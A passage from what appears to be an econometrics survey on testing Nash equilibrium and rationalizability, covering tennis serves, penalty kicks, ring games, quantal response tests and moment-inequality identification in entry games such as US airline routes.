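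The players' choices fit the prediction of independence less well. They switched direction too often, as people usually do when they try to be random, although less than O'Neill's subjects did.

Penalty kicks in football are a similar contest between a kicker and a goalkeeper. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) summarize the two main studies in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*. Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) collected all 459 penalties over three years in the top French and Italian leagues. Kickers aimed for the centre more often than goalkeepers stayed there, as their equilibrium model predicts. However, they rejected equal scoring rates across directions at the 10% level for five of the 27 kickers with at least five penalties, when chance would produce 2.7 rejections. Palacios-Huerta (2003) used 1,417 penalties and concentrated on players with at least 30. He rejected equal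 scoring rates at the 5% level for two of 22 kickers, about one more than chance would produce.

These tests are harder to interpret than those for tennis, because a kicker rarely faces the same goalkeeper twice, and each pairing is a different game. Suppose a kicker scores 90% of the time on either side against a weak goalkeeper and 70% on either side against a strong one. If 8 of 10 kicks against the weak goalkeeper go left, but only 2 of 10 against the strong one, the kicker's overall scoring rate is 86% on the left and 74% on the right. Equilibrium holds in both pairings, but the combined record seems to violate it. Chiappori and colleagues worked out which predictions still hold after this kind of averaging, while Palacios-Huerta's test does not account for it.

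### Why a pass says little about an individual player

A player who is far from equilibrium can still pass a test based on few observations. Ganzfried (2023), in *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, examined data on 500 people who each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer. In equilibrium, a player chooses each action with probability one third, independently in every round. Ganzfried compared each player's frequencies with one third, and counted runs of the same action to test for independence. Each of the two tests used a 2.5% significance level, so a player following the equilibrium strategy would fail at least one at most about 5% of the time.

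Twenty-seven players failed the frequency part of the test and 178 failed the sequence part, with ten failing both. The other 305 players (61%) passed both parts, and Ganzfried concludes that they were following the equilibrium strategy.

The data are too limited to support that conclusion. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always chose paper would win half the rounds and lose only a quarter. Yet with 50 rounds of data, the test would miss this pattern about half the time. The subjects also may not have been trying to play the equilibrium strategy, as Ganzfried notes, because their aim was to beat the computer.

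The same results are much more informative about the group than about individuals. If all 500 people had been randomizing evenly, at most about 25 should have failed, but 195 did. Many of them were therefore not playing the equilibrium strategy, although the test cannot identify which of the 305 who passed were.

Walker and Wooders's tennis test has the same limitation. In their example, if receivers covered the left on half of serves instead of two thirds, the server would win 68.5% of points on the left and 61% on the right. With 75 serves from one point game, a standard test would detect this difference only about 10% of the time. The joint test of all 40 point games would detect it only 58% of the time, according to their simulations.

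### Half a million serves

Gauriot and colleagues obtained far more data from Hawk-Eye, the camera system that tracks the ball at major tournaments. Their sample contains 465,262 serves from 3,172 men's and women's matches between 2005 and 2009. They found that with so many short point games, the earlier method rejects equilibrium even when players follow it, because the small errors in its thousands of approximate p-values add up.

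They replaced it with an exact test. Because win counts are whole numbers, an exact test can hit a chosen error rate only by deciding borderline cases at random. The p-value therefore varies a little from run to run, so they ran the test 10,000 times on the same data and reported how often it rejected equal win rates at the 5% level.

| | Serves | Share of runs that rejected equal win rates |
|---|---|---|
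| **Men, first serves** | 226,298 | 0.01% |
| **Men, second serves** | 86,702 | 2.6% |
| **Women, first serves** | 110,886 | 45% |
| **Women, second serves** | 41,376 | 16% |

The new test rejected every time for O'Neill's subjects. The men's result is strong evidence because the test is powerful. In simulations with 7,000 point games like the one in the example, receivers who covered the left 65% of the time instead of 66.7% gave servers win rates of 65.4% and 64.6%. The test detected that difference 85% of the time.

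The women's result is less clear. When Gauriot and colleagues split the sample by the receiver's ranking, their test clearly rejected equal win rates for the lower-ranked half of the women but came nowhere near rejecting them for the higher-ranked half. But a second version of the test, which uses no random draws and has less power, rejected equal win rates for women's second serves and not for their first. Any departure from equilibrium was small. Exploiting it fully would raise a player's chance of winning an even match from 50% to 51.4%, by a calculation that Gauriot and colleagues call an overestimate.

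Both men and women failed the test of independence. For a server who goes right half the time overall, the estimated chance of going right again after a serve to the right is 42% for men and 34% for women. Higher-ranked men were less predictable, but ranking made no difference among women.

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) dispute both parts of this picture in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*. They argue that predictable serving need not violate equilibrium. Repeating a serve from the previous point may make the server more accurate or the receiver better at returning it, an effect they call muscle memory. If so, the game depends on earlier play, and so do the equilibrium strategies.

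They also reject equal win rates for most of the elite players they study, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic. They add a third serve direction, straight at the receiver's body, and require all three directions to be equally good at each score and after each sequence of recent serves. This is much stricter than requiring equality over a whole match, where an advantage to serving left in some situations can cancel an advantage to serving right in others. They estimate that Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by always choosing the best direction.

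That figure assumes that Djokovic would not adapt, and Anderson and colleagues do not advise players to try the strategy. Part of the gain comes from the scoring system, which magnifies small advantages. A server who wins 55% of points wins 62% of service games. Their method also needs more assumptions than a simple comparison of win rates. There are 324 combinations of score and recent serves, too many to estimate separately, so they use a parametric model with 44 parameters for each pair of players. The evidence for equilibrium is much stronger as a description of average win rates among top men than as a description of how they choose each serve.

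Anderson and colleagues attribute most of the errors to servers' mistaken beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, not to an inability to choose well given those beliefs. Rationalizability allows mistaken beliefs about an opponent's play. In the two-direction serving game, as in the entry game, every action is rationalizable, so no pattern of serves could refute rationalizability. Testing it requires a game in which reasoning about others rules out at least one action.

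### Ring games

*Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland 2015) used games in which each player's earnings depend only on their own choice and that of the next player in a ring. In a simple version, four people each choose A or B. Persons 1, 2 and 3 each earn 10 by matching the next person's choice, and person 4 earns 10 by choosing A, whatever the others do. In a second game, person 4 earns 10 by choosing B instead, and nothing else changes.

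Rationalizability and Nash equilibrium both predict that everyone chooses A in the first game and B in the second. But the further a person is from the change, the more reasoning they need to see why they should respond. Person 4 only has to notice their own payoffs. Person 3 also has to expect person 4 to be rational. Person 2 has to expect person 3 to work that out, and person 1 has to expect person 2 to reason this way. These steps correspond to the rounds of level-k rationality, and Kneeland calls the number of steps a subject completes their order of rationality.

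In Kneeland's experiment, each subject made eight choices, one in each position of two four-player ring games that differed only in the last player's payoffs. The table shows how many subjects reached each order of rationality.

| Order of rationality | Position where it is needed | Share who reached at least this order |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Person 4 | 93% |
| **2** | Person 3 | 71% |
| **3** | Person 2 | 44% |
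| **4** | Person 1 | 22% |

By subtraction, 22% stopped at the first order, 27% at the second and 22% at the third. Only a further 22% reached the depth needed to play the rationalizable action in every position. The other subjects' choices are inconsistent with both rationalizability and Nash equilibrium, which make the same predictions in these games.

Choices alone are not enough to establish these orders. A subject in position 2 who never thinks about person 4 could still happen to expect A from person 3 in the first game and B in the second, and so choose correctly both times and appear to have reasoned for three rounds. Kneeland rules this out with an exclusion restriction, the assumption that people do not respond to changes in payoffs beyond the depth of their reasoning. Under this assumption, a second-order subject in position 2 may hold any belief about person 3, but must hold the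 same belief in both games and so make the same choice.

This assumption is weaker than those in the behavioural level-k model because Kneeland does not need to specify what anyone believes. A researcher using the level-k model usually assumes that the least sophisticated type chooses at random, then calculates what every other type will do. If that initial assumption is wrong, the researcher may misclassify subjects.

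The main challenge is that a subject's order may not carry over to other games. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) argue that the choice of game can affect the order a researcher identifies and even make it invalid. They designed a new class of games, called e-ring games, and compared how the same subjects were classified in these and in standard games. A ring game presents the steps of the argument one neighbour at a time, which may lead people to reason further than they would in a market or an auction. If so, the 22% share could be quite different outside ring games.

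The choices also don't show why subjects stop. A subject who chooses A both times in position 2 may be unable to follow the argument, or may follow it but doubt that person 3 will. Both subjects would be assigned the same order. If they knew the other players were experts, the doubter might switch, but the subject who could not follow the argument would not.

### Quantal response equilibrium

Another way to explain failures of Nash equilibrium is to let players make mistakes while keeping their beliefs correct. In quantal response equilibrium, each player adds a random shock to the expected payoff of every action and chooses the action with the highest total. Players correctly anticipate how likely these shocks make others to choose each action. Mathematically, this is the same as a Bayesian Nash equilibrium in which each player's shocks are their type.

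Most applications assume a particular distribution for the shocks, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(λu), where u is its expected payoff and λ measures how strongly the player responds to payoffs. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) found across ten sets of laboratory data that models that allow for errors or limited reasoning predict choices better than Nash equilibrium does.

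A good fit proves little about quantal response equilibrium if the researcher can choose any distribution for the shocks. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok proved in 2008 that, without strong assumptions about the shocks, the model can fit any choice frequencies in a single game. Suppose people choose an action 90% of the time even though it pays 10 less than the only alternative. The model fits this behaviour if the action's shock, relative to the alternative's, is +11 with probability 0.9 and −99 with probability 0.1. The average shock is 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 99 = 0, but 90% of the time the shock is large enough to outweigh the lower payoff.

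In *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018) make the hypothesis testable by assuming that the distribution of shocks stays the same when payoffs change. If the inferior action now pays only 5 less, people must choose it at least 90% of the time. If they choose it only 60% of the time, no single distribution can explain both games.

With more than two actions, the condition is less obvious. Let uₘ be the list of a player's expected payoffs in game m, πₘ the list of choice probabilities, and V(uₘ) the average payoff, including the shocks, from choosing the best action each time. When the game changes from m to m + 1, the player could ignore the change and respond to each set of shocks exactly as before. The change in an action's payoff would then count only as often as the player chose that action. Choosing again from scratch must be at least as good, so

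V(uₘ₊₁) ≥ V(uₘ) + πₘ · (uₘ₊₁ − uₘ).

Now take several games in order and return to the first. Adding up the inequalities cancels the unknown values of V and leaves

Σₘ πₘ · (uₘ₊₁ − uₘ) ≤ 0.

This condition, called cyclic monotonicity, is closely related to Afriat's condition for consumers, with V in place of utility. It contains only choice probabilities and expected payoffs, which the researcher can estimate from the observed choices and the known payoff table. Since the estimates come from a sample, the conditions are moment inequalities. The test statistic adds up the squared violations, each measured in standard errors, and a simulation gives the critical value.

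Melo and colleagues tested the condition on 96 students who played four versions of O'Neill's card game, which resembles matching pennies but has more choices. Each player chooses card 1, card 2 or the joker. The four games differ only in the row player's payoffs. In game 2, for example, the row player earns 55 instead of 30 when both choose the joker.

| Share choosing the joker | Row, Nash | Row, observed | Column, Nash | Column, observed |
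|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1** | 33% | 38% | 33% | 37% |
| **Game 2** | 33% | 44% | 18% | 20% |
| **Game 3** | 33% | 20% | 47% | 42% |
| **Game 4** | 33% | 31% | 40% | 37% |

The Nash prediction for the row player is the same in every game, because row's choices have to keep the column player indifferent and column's payoffs never change. Only the column player has to adjust. In the experiment, column players did roughly that, but row players also reacted to their own payoffs.

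Four games give 20 cycles, and so 20 inequalities for each role. For all subjects together, the test statistic was 68.2, above the critical value of 30.0, so the test rejects quantal response equilibrium. All the violations came from the row players, and the column players' statistic was zero.

When both players choose card 1, the row player earns 20 in game 4, compared with 10 in game 1. The share of row players choosing card 1 rose from 27% to 47%, and the share choosing card 2 fell from 35% to 22%. But column players, who earn more from matching on card 1, also chose it more often, and the row player's best reply to card 1 is card 2. Given the column players' actual choices, the row player's expected payoff rose by 3.2 for card 2 and by 1.7 for card 1, so row players moved towards the card that had gained less. A failure to anticipate the column players' response can explain this, but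 random errors from a fixed distribution cannot.

The rejection depends on assuming that people all draw their shocks from the same distribution, play a single equilibrium and value money in a particular way. Melo and colleagues checked the last assumption by allowing for different degrees of risk aversion, which did not change the results for the whole group.

Melo and colleagues relaxed the first assumption by testing each subject separately. They used the subject's own choices in the opposite role to estimate what the subject expected from opponents. The test then rejected the hypothesis for only 29 of the 96 subjects at the 5% level. When they used opponents' actual choices instead, the test rejected it for 7 subjects as row players and 16 as column players. They take this as a sign that people differ and that the hypothesis is more plausible once the test allows for those differences.

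Low power could also explain much of the improvement. In two of the three sessions, subjects played only two of the four games, for 20 rounds each. In the third, they played each game in the sequence for 10 rounds. Melo and colleagues report good power in simulations, but with at least 250 rounds of each game. In the individual tests based on subjects' own choices, the average subject's observed frequencies violated 42% of the inequalities, so many subjects passed because their violations were measured too imprecisely for the test to reject. These individual tests also examine only whether a person responds sensibly to some belief about others. Since subjects met new opponents at random in each round, the tests cannot establish whether any particular person and their opponents were in equilibrium.

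## Payoff parameters when equilibrium is replaced by rationalizability

Outside the laboratory, economists usually estimate firms' payoffs by assuming that the firms play a Nash equilibrium. To find out how much these estimates depend on that assumption, Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer replaced equilibrium with level-k rationality in several simple games and compared the identified sets.

### An entry game in which firms know each other's profits

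In their version of the two-firm entry game, firm 1 earns t₁ if it enters alone, t₁ − δ₁ if both firms enter, and nothing if it stays out. Firm 2's profits are likewise t₂, t₂ − δ₂ and zero. The firms know all these numbers. The observer sees only which firms enter, in many markets with different values of t₁ and t₂. The observer wants to learn the competition effects δ₁ and δ₂, the amounts each firm loses when its rival also enters.

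A level-1 rational firm stays out if its t is below 0, because it would lose money even if its rival stayed out. It enters if its t is above δ, because it would make money even if its rival entered. In between, either choice can be a best response, depending on what the firm expects its rival to do. The table lists the outcomes that level 1 permits.

| | t₂ below 0 | t₂ between 0 and δ₂ | t₂ above δ₂ |
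|---|---|---|---|
| **t₁ below 0** | Neither enters | Neither, or only firm 2 | Only firm 2 |
| **t₁ between 0 and δ₁** | Neither, or only firm 1 | Any outcome | Only firm 2, or both |
| **t₁ above δ₁** | Only firm 1 | Only firm 1, or both | Both enter |

At level 2, if t₁ is between 0 and δ₁ and t₂ is above δ₂, firm 1 knows that firm 2 will enter, so it stays out. The same reasoning leaves a single outcome in each of the four cells that had two. In the middle cell, any outcome is still possible, and further rounds of reasoning change nothing. Pure-strategy Nash play differs from level 2 only in the middle cell, where it requires exactly one firm to enter.

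Suppose t₁ and t₂ are independent standard normals and both competition effects are 0.5, the value Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer used in a simulation. Each firm's t is then below 0 in 50% of markets, between 0 and 0.5 in 19%, and above 0.5 in 31%. Combining these probabilities gives the share of markets that can have each outcome.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 and above | Pure-strategy Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
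| **Both enter** | 9.5% to 25.0% | 9.5% to 13.2% | 9.5% |
| **Neither enters** | 25.0% to 47.8% | 25.0% to 28.7% | 25.0% |
| **Only firm 1 enters** | 15.4% to 34.6% | 30.9% to 34.6% | 30.9% to 34.6% |

The level-1 ranges come from moment inequalities such as

P(t₁ ≥ δ₁, t₂ ≥ δ₂) ≤ P(both enter) ≤ P(t₁ ≥ 0, t₂ ≥ 0).

With these numbers, the left-hand side is 0.309² = 0.095 and the right-hand side is 0.5² = 0.25.

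Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer point out that these inequalities are not sharp. For example, suppose both firms enter 10% of markets, only firm 1 enters 16%, only firm 2 enters 34%, and neither enters the remaining 40%. Each share is within its level-1 range, but firm 1 enters only 26% of markets when it should enter at least 31%, the share where it would profit whatever firm 2 does. A sharp test would also have to check combinations of outcomes.

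### What entry rates reveal about competition

Now suppose the observer knows that the competition effect is the same for both firms but not its value. Both firms enter in 9.5% of markets, neither enters in 25%, and only one enters in the other 65.5%, split equally between firm 1 and firm 2.

If the firms play pure-strategy Nash equilibria, both enter only when each can make money with the other in the market. As *Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification* (2019) explains, the probability of this outcome depends on the competition effects but not on which equilibrium the firms select. Here, the 9.5% share implies that δ is exactly 0.5.

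If the firms are only level-1 rational, some markets with two entrants may have two entrants by mistake. Two firms can therefore make money together in at most 9.5% of markets, so δ must be at least 0.5. δ has no upper limit. If δ were 3, two firms could almost never make money together, but in about 25% of markets each could make money alone. Within that 25%, both firms might enter by mistake in 9.5% of all markets, and only one might enter in the remaining 15.5%. This behaviour is rationalizable, so assuming higher levels of rationality does not give an upper limit either.

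Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer found the same contrast when they allowed the two effects to differ. They simulated pure-strategy Nash play in which firm 2 always enters when either firm could be the only entrant. Assuming pure-strategy Nash play confined the effects to a small area around the true values, while level-1 rationality gave only a minimum for each. (They write the effect as a negative number, α = −δ, so they describe this as an upper bound.)

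If the probabilities are known exactly and the shocks are independent, the set of parameters consistent with Nash equilibrium is a short curve from the true values, δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.5, to δ₁ = 0.68 and δ₂ = 0.30. The observer cannot tell whether firm 2 enters more often because of equilibrium selection or because competition hurts it less. Under level-1 rationalizability, δ₁ must be at least 0.5 and δ₂ at least 0.30.

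Even these minimums depend on assuming a normal distribution. Magnac, commenting on Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer, pointed out that only the probabilities of the nine cells in the first table matter. Each of the four corner cells produces a different outcome with certainty. An observer who allowed any distribution could therefore set each corner's probability to the observed share of its outcome, and every value of δ would fit, even under Nash equilibrium. To learn anything about δ without a distributional assumption, the observer needs covariates that shift profits.

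Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer also suggest a way to search over distributions. The observer lists possible values of t₁ and t₂ and tries different probabilities for them along with different competition effects. For each combination, the observer uses a linear program to check whether any rule for selecting outcomes in the middle cell reproduces the observed shares. If one does, the combination belongs to the identified set.

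### Why level 2 and Nash equilibrium are not equivalent

When firms can use mixed strategies, Nash equilibrium and level-2 rationality both allow any outcome in the middle cell, but they allow different sets of probabilities for those outcomes. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer's conclusion that the two then place the same restrictions on the data therefore holds only for which outcomes can occur.

In the mixed equilibrium, firm 1 enters with probability t₂/δ₂, which makes firm 2 indifferent, and firm 2 enters with probability t₁/δ₁. If δ₁ and δ₂ are both 0.5 and t₁ and t₂ are both 0.25, each firm enters half the time, so both enter 25% of the time. Under rationalizability, both could enter every time. Over all markets, Nash play with mixing allows at most 10.4% to have two entrants and at most 26.0% to have none. At level 2, these maximums are 13.2% and 28.7%.

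Mixing also links the two outcomes, because firms that randomize sometimes both enter and sometimes both stay out. In the earlier example, 25% of markets are empty, which is exactly the share in which neither firm could make money as the only entrant. Under equilibrium, the firms therefore never mix, and the 9.5% of markets with two entrants again imply that δ is 0.5. Rationalizability allows any δ of at least 0.5, because firms can enter by mistake without staying out by mistake.

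A sharp analysis of Nash play must account for such links. Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari (2011) developed a general method for doing so in *Sharp Identification Regions in Models With Convex Moment Predictions*. For each pair of values of t₁ and t₂, they list the equilibria and the outcome probabilities in each. Since the selection rule is unknown, any weighted average of these probabilities is possible. Averaging over all markets then gives every outcome distribution that the model can produce for a given δ. That δ belongs to the identified set if the observed distribution is one of them.

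To check this, the observer can give each outcome a positive or negative weight and add up the weighted shares. δ is in the identified set if and only if, for every choice of weights, the observed total is no larger than it would be if firms always played the equilibrium that made it largest. For example, a positive weight on two entrants and a large negative weight on empty markets captures the link described above. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* notes that the same reasoning applies to correlated equilibrium, in which players can coordinate through shared signals.

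Botosaru, Loh and Muris (2026), in *An Adversarial Approach to Identification, Computation, and Inference*, obtain the same identified set for the two-firm game with a different method. They treat the selection rule as another hidden variable and use linear programs to measure how closely the model can match the observed distribution. Their method also lets the observer add some restrictions on equilibrium selection. This can be difficult with the earlier method because these restrictions may make the set of possible distributions nonconvex.

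### Private information and bounds on beliefs

In the second example of Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer, each firm knows its own t but not its rival's. A firm that expects its rival to enter with probability p expects to earn t − δp, and enters if this is positive. Suppose that both firms have the same δ and that each firm's t is m plus an independent standard normal shock. Let lₖ and uₖ be the lowest and highest probabilities of entry at level k, and let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Then

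lₖ = Φ(m − δuₖ₋₁) and uₖ = Φ(m − δlₖ₋₁), starting from l₀ = 0 and u₀ = 1.

A firm is least likely to enter when it has the most pessimistic belief that the previous round allows, and most likely to enter when it has the most optimistic one. From level 2 onwards, the firms must also know the distribution of each other's shocks. The table gives the bounds for two versions of the game.

| | Weak competition (m = 0, δ = 0.5) | Strong competition (m = 2, δ = 4) |
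|---|---|---|
| **Level 1** | 30.9% to 50.0% | 2.3% to 97.7% |
| **Level 2** | 40.1% to 43.9% | 2.8% to 97.2% |
| **Level 3** | 41.3% to 42.0% | 3.0% to 97.0% |
| **Limit** | 41.7% | 3.0% to 97.0% |

With weak competition, there is a single equilibrium, in which each firm enters 41.7% of the time, and the bounds converge to it. With strong competition, there are three equilibria. In one, each firm enters half the time. In the other two, one firm enters 97% of the time and the other 3%. The bounds then converge to a box that contains all three equilibria but also outcomes that are not equilibria, such as each firm entering 97% of the time.

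These bounds are easy to compute because the observer does not have to find the equilibria. To estimate δ, the observer computes the bounds for each possible value of δ and keeps the values whose bounds contain the observed entry rate. Suppose that m is 0 and each firm enters 45% of markets.

| Assumption | Values of δ that fit |
|---|---|
| **Level 1** | At least 0.13 |
| **Level 2** | 0.25 to 0.34, or at least 1.30 |
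| **Level 3** | 0.275 to 0.283, or at least 3.6 |
| **Rationalizability** | 0.28, or at least 4.2 |
| **Both firms play the same equilibrium strategy everywhere** | 0.28 |

Assuming higher levels of rationality narrows the lower range to the equilibrium value but never rules out very strong competition. When δ is large, a firm's decision depends heavily on what it expects its rival to do, so a wide range of entry rates is rationalizable. Equilibrium rules out these large values because it requires firms' expectations to be correct.

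In a comment published with Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer's paper, Collard-Wexler found the same pattern in real data on makers of ready-mix concrete in American towns at least 20 miles from any other sizeable town. Concrete cannot be trucked for much more than an hour, so each town is a separate market. In the model, a firm's profit depended on the town's population, the number of competitors and a private shock.

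Collard-Wexler computed the identified set for up to 100 rounds of reasoning. The smallest effect of a competitor that fitted the data rose from 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of the private shock over about the first 30 rounds and then stayed there. Without equilibrium, the data therefore indicate that competition reduces profits but put no upper limit on the reduction. Collard-Wexler treated the estimated entry rates as exact, so the bounds do not allow for sampling error.

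Collard-Wexler also questioned whether such a model exaggerates firms' uncertainty. In the concrete industry, a firm has only about a 5% chance of entering or leaving in a given year, and two firms enter at once less than 1% of the time. A firm can usually see who is already in the market and study how rivals behaved in similar towns. Rationalizability seems better suited to new situations, such as when American internet providers had to choose between two incompatible modem technologies in 1997 and had no earlier decisions to learn from.

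### Learning from variation between markets

Covariates can remove much of this uncertainty if they make a rival's behaviour predictable. Suppose that firm 1's m is 0 in every market but firm 2's profitability varies. In some markets, firm 2 could never make money, and firm 1 enters 50% of the time. In others, firm 2 makes money whatever firm 1 does, so it is certain to enter, and firm 1 enters 45% of the time.

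If firm 1 is level-2 rational, it knows that firm 2 will enter the second group of markets, so firm 1's entry rate there must equal Φ(−δ₁), which gives δ₁ = 0.13. If firm 1 is only level-1 rational, it may not realize that firm 2 will enter, so competition might hurt it more than its entry rate suggests. The observer can then conclude only that δ₁ is at least 0.13.

Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer prove general versions of both results. With level-1 rationality, the effects of covariates on profits are identified if each firm has a covariate that can take arbitrarily large values and the other covariates vary enough, but the competition effect has only a lower bound. With level-2 rationality, all the parameters are identified if covariates that the firms can see push the rival's probability of entry arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1. In practice, few markets may have such extreme covariates, and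 the estimates would depend heavily on those few.

The same variation lets us reject a level of rationality. Suppose there is a third group of markets, where firm 2's entry is uncertain and firm 1 enters only 30% of the time. At level 2, the earlier markets imply that δ₁ is 0.13, so firm 1 should enter at least 45% of the time even if it is certain that firm 2 will enter. No value of δ₁ fits both groups, so the identified set is empty. At level 1, any δ₁ of at least 0.52 fits, because firm 1 may have been too optimistic in the markets where firm 2 was certain to enter.

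An empty set at level 2 means that some firms are not level-2 rational, provided the maintained assumptions about profits and shocks are correct. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer use this to bound the level that all firms in the population reach. The observer raises the level k until the data no longer fit, which rules out that level and all higher ones. The method does not give a level for each firm.

Data can fit a high level even when firms do not reason that far. In the game with weak competition, suppose 57% of firms are sure their rivals will stay out and 43% are sure their rivals will enter. The first group enters 50% of the time and the second 30.9%, for an average of 41.7%, which is the equilibrium rate. The data therefore fit every level, even though no firm's belief is consistent with level 2. Khan, another commentator, warned against testing one level after another until a test rejects,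 because errors in the individual tests can lead to the wrong level even in large samples.

Aguirregabiria notes that even if payoffs are known exactly, it may only be possible to bound what firms will do after a change in policy, as in models with several equilibria. In the game with strong competition, an observer who knew m and δ exactly could predict only that each firm will enter between 3% and 97% of the time. In their reply, Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer suggest assuming that firms' beliefs lie at some point between the bounds and estimating that point from the data. This would give a single prediction, but it adds an assumption about beliefs that rationalizability was meant to avoid.

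### Price competition and forward-looking firms

How much the equilibrium assumption adds to rationalizability depends on the game. Molinari and Rosen (2007), in *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Games*, examined supermodular games, in which a higher action by one player makes the others want to choose higher actions. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) showed that the highest and lowest rationalizable strategies in such games are Nash equilibria, so if there is only one equilibrium, it is the only rationalizable outcome.

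The two-firm entry game becomes supermodular if we treat staying out as the higher action for one firm. This is why the box in the game with strong competition has equilibria at two of its corners. The relabelling does not work with three or more competing firms, so rationalizability could be much less informative in those games.

Molinari and Rosen's main example is price competition between two firms with similar products. Suppose that firm 1 sells 10 − 2p₁ + p₂ units at prices p₁ and p₂, that firm 2's demand is the mirror image, and that each unit costs c to produce. A firm that expects its rival to charge b maximizes its profit by charging

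p = (10 + b + 2c)/4.

If the observer sees both firms charging 5, then c = 5 − b/2. In a Nash equilibrium, each firm expects the actual price, so b = 5 and c = 2.5. If the firms are only level-1 rational but both know that prices cannot exceed 10, each may expect any price from 0 to 10, so c could be anything from 0 to 5. At level 2, each firm expects its rival to charge a best response to some price in that range, which narrows c to between 2 and 3. At level 3, c is between about 2.4 and 2.6. A few rounds of reasoning therefore give almost the same estimate as equilibrium here, whereas in the entry example even unlimited rounds did not rule out very large competition effects.

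In real data, costs and demand vary from market to market, so Molinari and Rosen turn these bounds into moment inequalities by multiplying each one by observed factors that affect costs, such as wages, and averaging the results. The observer can estimate demand separately, without assuming how firms form their beliefs, if unobserved shifts in demand are unrelated to those cost factors. Without the price limit, a level-1 firm could expect any price, however high, and its own price would have no upper bound.

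Aguirregabiria extended the approach to firms that plan ahead. In his two-period entry game, a firm that is active in the first period does not pay the entry cost in the second. A firm may therefore enter at a loss in the first period to be in a better position in the second. The observer wants to learn the other parameters and also the firm's discount factor, which is the weight it gives to the next period's profit.

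Suppose a firm enters even when it would lose 3 in the first period without a rival, and being active can raise its expected second-period profit by at most 5. The discount factor must then be at least 3/5. Level-1 rationality implies this bound, but the observer must know the other parameters or have enough variation in covariates to narrow them down. Aguirregabiria proves that with level-2 rationality and a suitable covariate that can take any value, the data determine all the parameters, including the discount factor.

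Bounding beliefs is more complicated in a dynamic game because a firm has to consider how its rival will respond later. The belief least favourable to entering now is that the rival will also enter now, and that it is as likely as possible to be active later if the firm enters and as unlikely as possible if the firm stays out. Aguirregabiria needs further restrictions on payoffs or beliefs to ensure that a firm is always less willing to enter when it thinks its rival is more likely to enter.

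### Telling equilibrium from other rationalizable play

To tell which kind of behaviour produced the data, Kashaev and Salcedo first assume only that play is rationalizable and that the hidden shocks are normally distributed. They use markets with extreme covariates to identify the payoff parameters, including the correlation between the firms' hidden shocks. Once these are known, they use variation in the covariates to recover how often each outcome occurs at every combination of t₁ and t₂.

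The observer can then check behaviour directly in the middle cell of the entry table. If both competition effects are 0.5 and t₁ and t₂ are both 0.25, each firm enters half the time in the mixed equilibrium. Under any mixture of the three equilibria, both firms enter together exactly as often as both stay out, and neither outcome occurs more than 25% of the time. If both firms enter together 40% of the time, their play is rationalizable but does not fit any mixture of Nash equilibria.

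Kashaev and Salcedo prove that if the covariates can affect behaviour other than through profits, an observer who knows the payoffs may still be unable to tell Nash play from other rationalizable play. This is because deviations from equilibrium in different markets can cancel out.

Suppose that t₁ = 0.3 and t₂ = 0.2 in half of the markets, and the values are reversed in the other half. In the mixed equilibrium, both firms enter 24% of the time and neither enters 24% of the time in every market. An observer who cannot tell the two groups of markets apart would see the same averages if both firms entered 48% of the time in the first group and never in the second, while no firm entered 48% of the time in the second group and this never happened in the first. But if a covariate raised the first group's share to 75% without changing behaviour within either group, this second pattern would have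 both firms entering in 36% of markets and no firm entering in 12%. In equilibrium, both figures would still be 24%.

Kashaev and Salcedo extend the result to firms that collude or that choose the action with the highest worst-case profit. An observer can still identify which behaviour produced the data but may no longer be able to determine all the payoffs. For example, a firm that considers only the worst case enters when t is above δ, as if its rival were always present. The observer can learn from its behaviour how much it would earn with a rival, but not how much more it would earn alone.

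## How a moment-inequality test is computed

In the entry examples so far, the observer knew each entry rate exactly. With data from only a few hundred markets, the observer has to estimate the rates, and sampling error can make the estimates violate an inequality even at the true parameter values. A moment-inequality test checks whether the violations at a given parameter value are too large to attribute to chance. The values that pass form a confidence set.

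Researchers obtain the inequalities mainly by bounding how often each outcome should occur when the equilibrium selection rule is unknown, or by comparing what players earned with what they would have earned by acting differently.

### Bounds on outcome probabilities

If firms play pure-strategy Nash equilibria, an outcome must occur whenever it is the only equilibrium, and it can occur only when it is one of the equilibria. For every outcome y and every set of observed market characteristics X,

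P(y is the only equilibrium | X) ≤ P(y | X) ≤ P(y is an equilibrium | X).

Tamer (2003) derived inequalities of this kind for games with two firms. Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets*, extended them to larger games. The gap between the upper and lower bounds is the probability that y is one of several equilibria. The firms may select among those equilibria in any way, and their selection may differ across markets.

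Earlier studies of entry had avoided the selection problem by assuming that every firm hurts its rivals equally. Under that assumption, a market's equilibria may differ in which firms enter, but they all have the same number of entrants. Without it, a market might have one equilibrium in which one large airline enters and another in which two small ones do.

With more than two firms, the observer usually has to simulate the bounds. For each market, the observer draws the hidden parts of profits many times and checks which combinations of entrants are equilibria at each draw. With six potential entrants, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations to check. If only one combination is an equilibrium, the draw counts towards both its lower and upper bounds. If several are, the draw counts only towards their upper bounds.

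This approach makes no assumption about how an equilibrium is selected, but it does assume a distribution for the hidden shocks. Ciliberto and Tamer assume that the shocks are normally distributed and independent of the observed characteristics, and that the firms know one another's profits.

### Airline routes in the United States

Ciliberto and Tamer applied the method to 2,742 markets in the second quarter of 2001, where a market is a trip between two airports in either direction. The potential entrants were American, Delta, United, Southwest, a group of four medium-sized national carriers and a group of small low-cost carriers. The model requires a variable that affects one airline's profit but not its rivals'. Ciliberto and Tamer used the extra distance the airline would fly if it routed passengers through its nearest hub.

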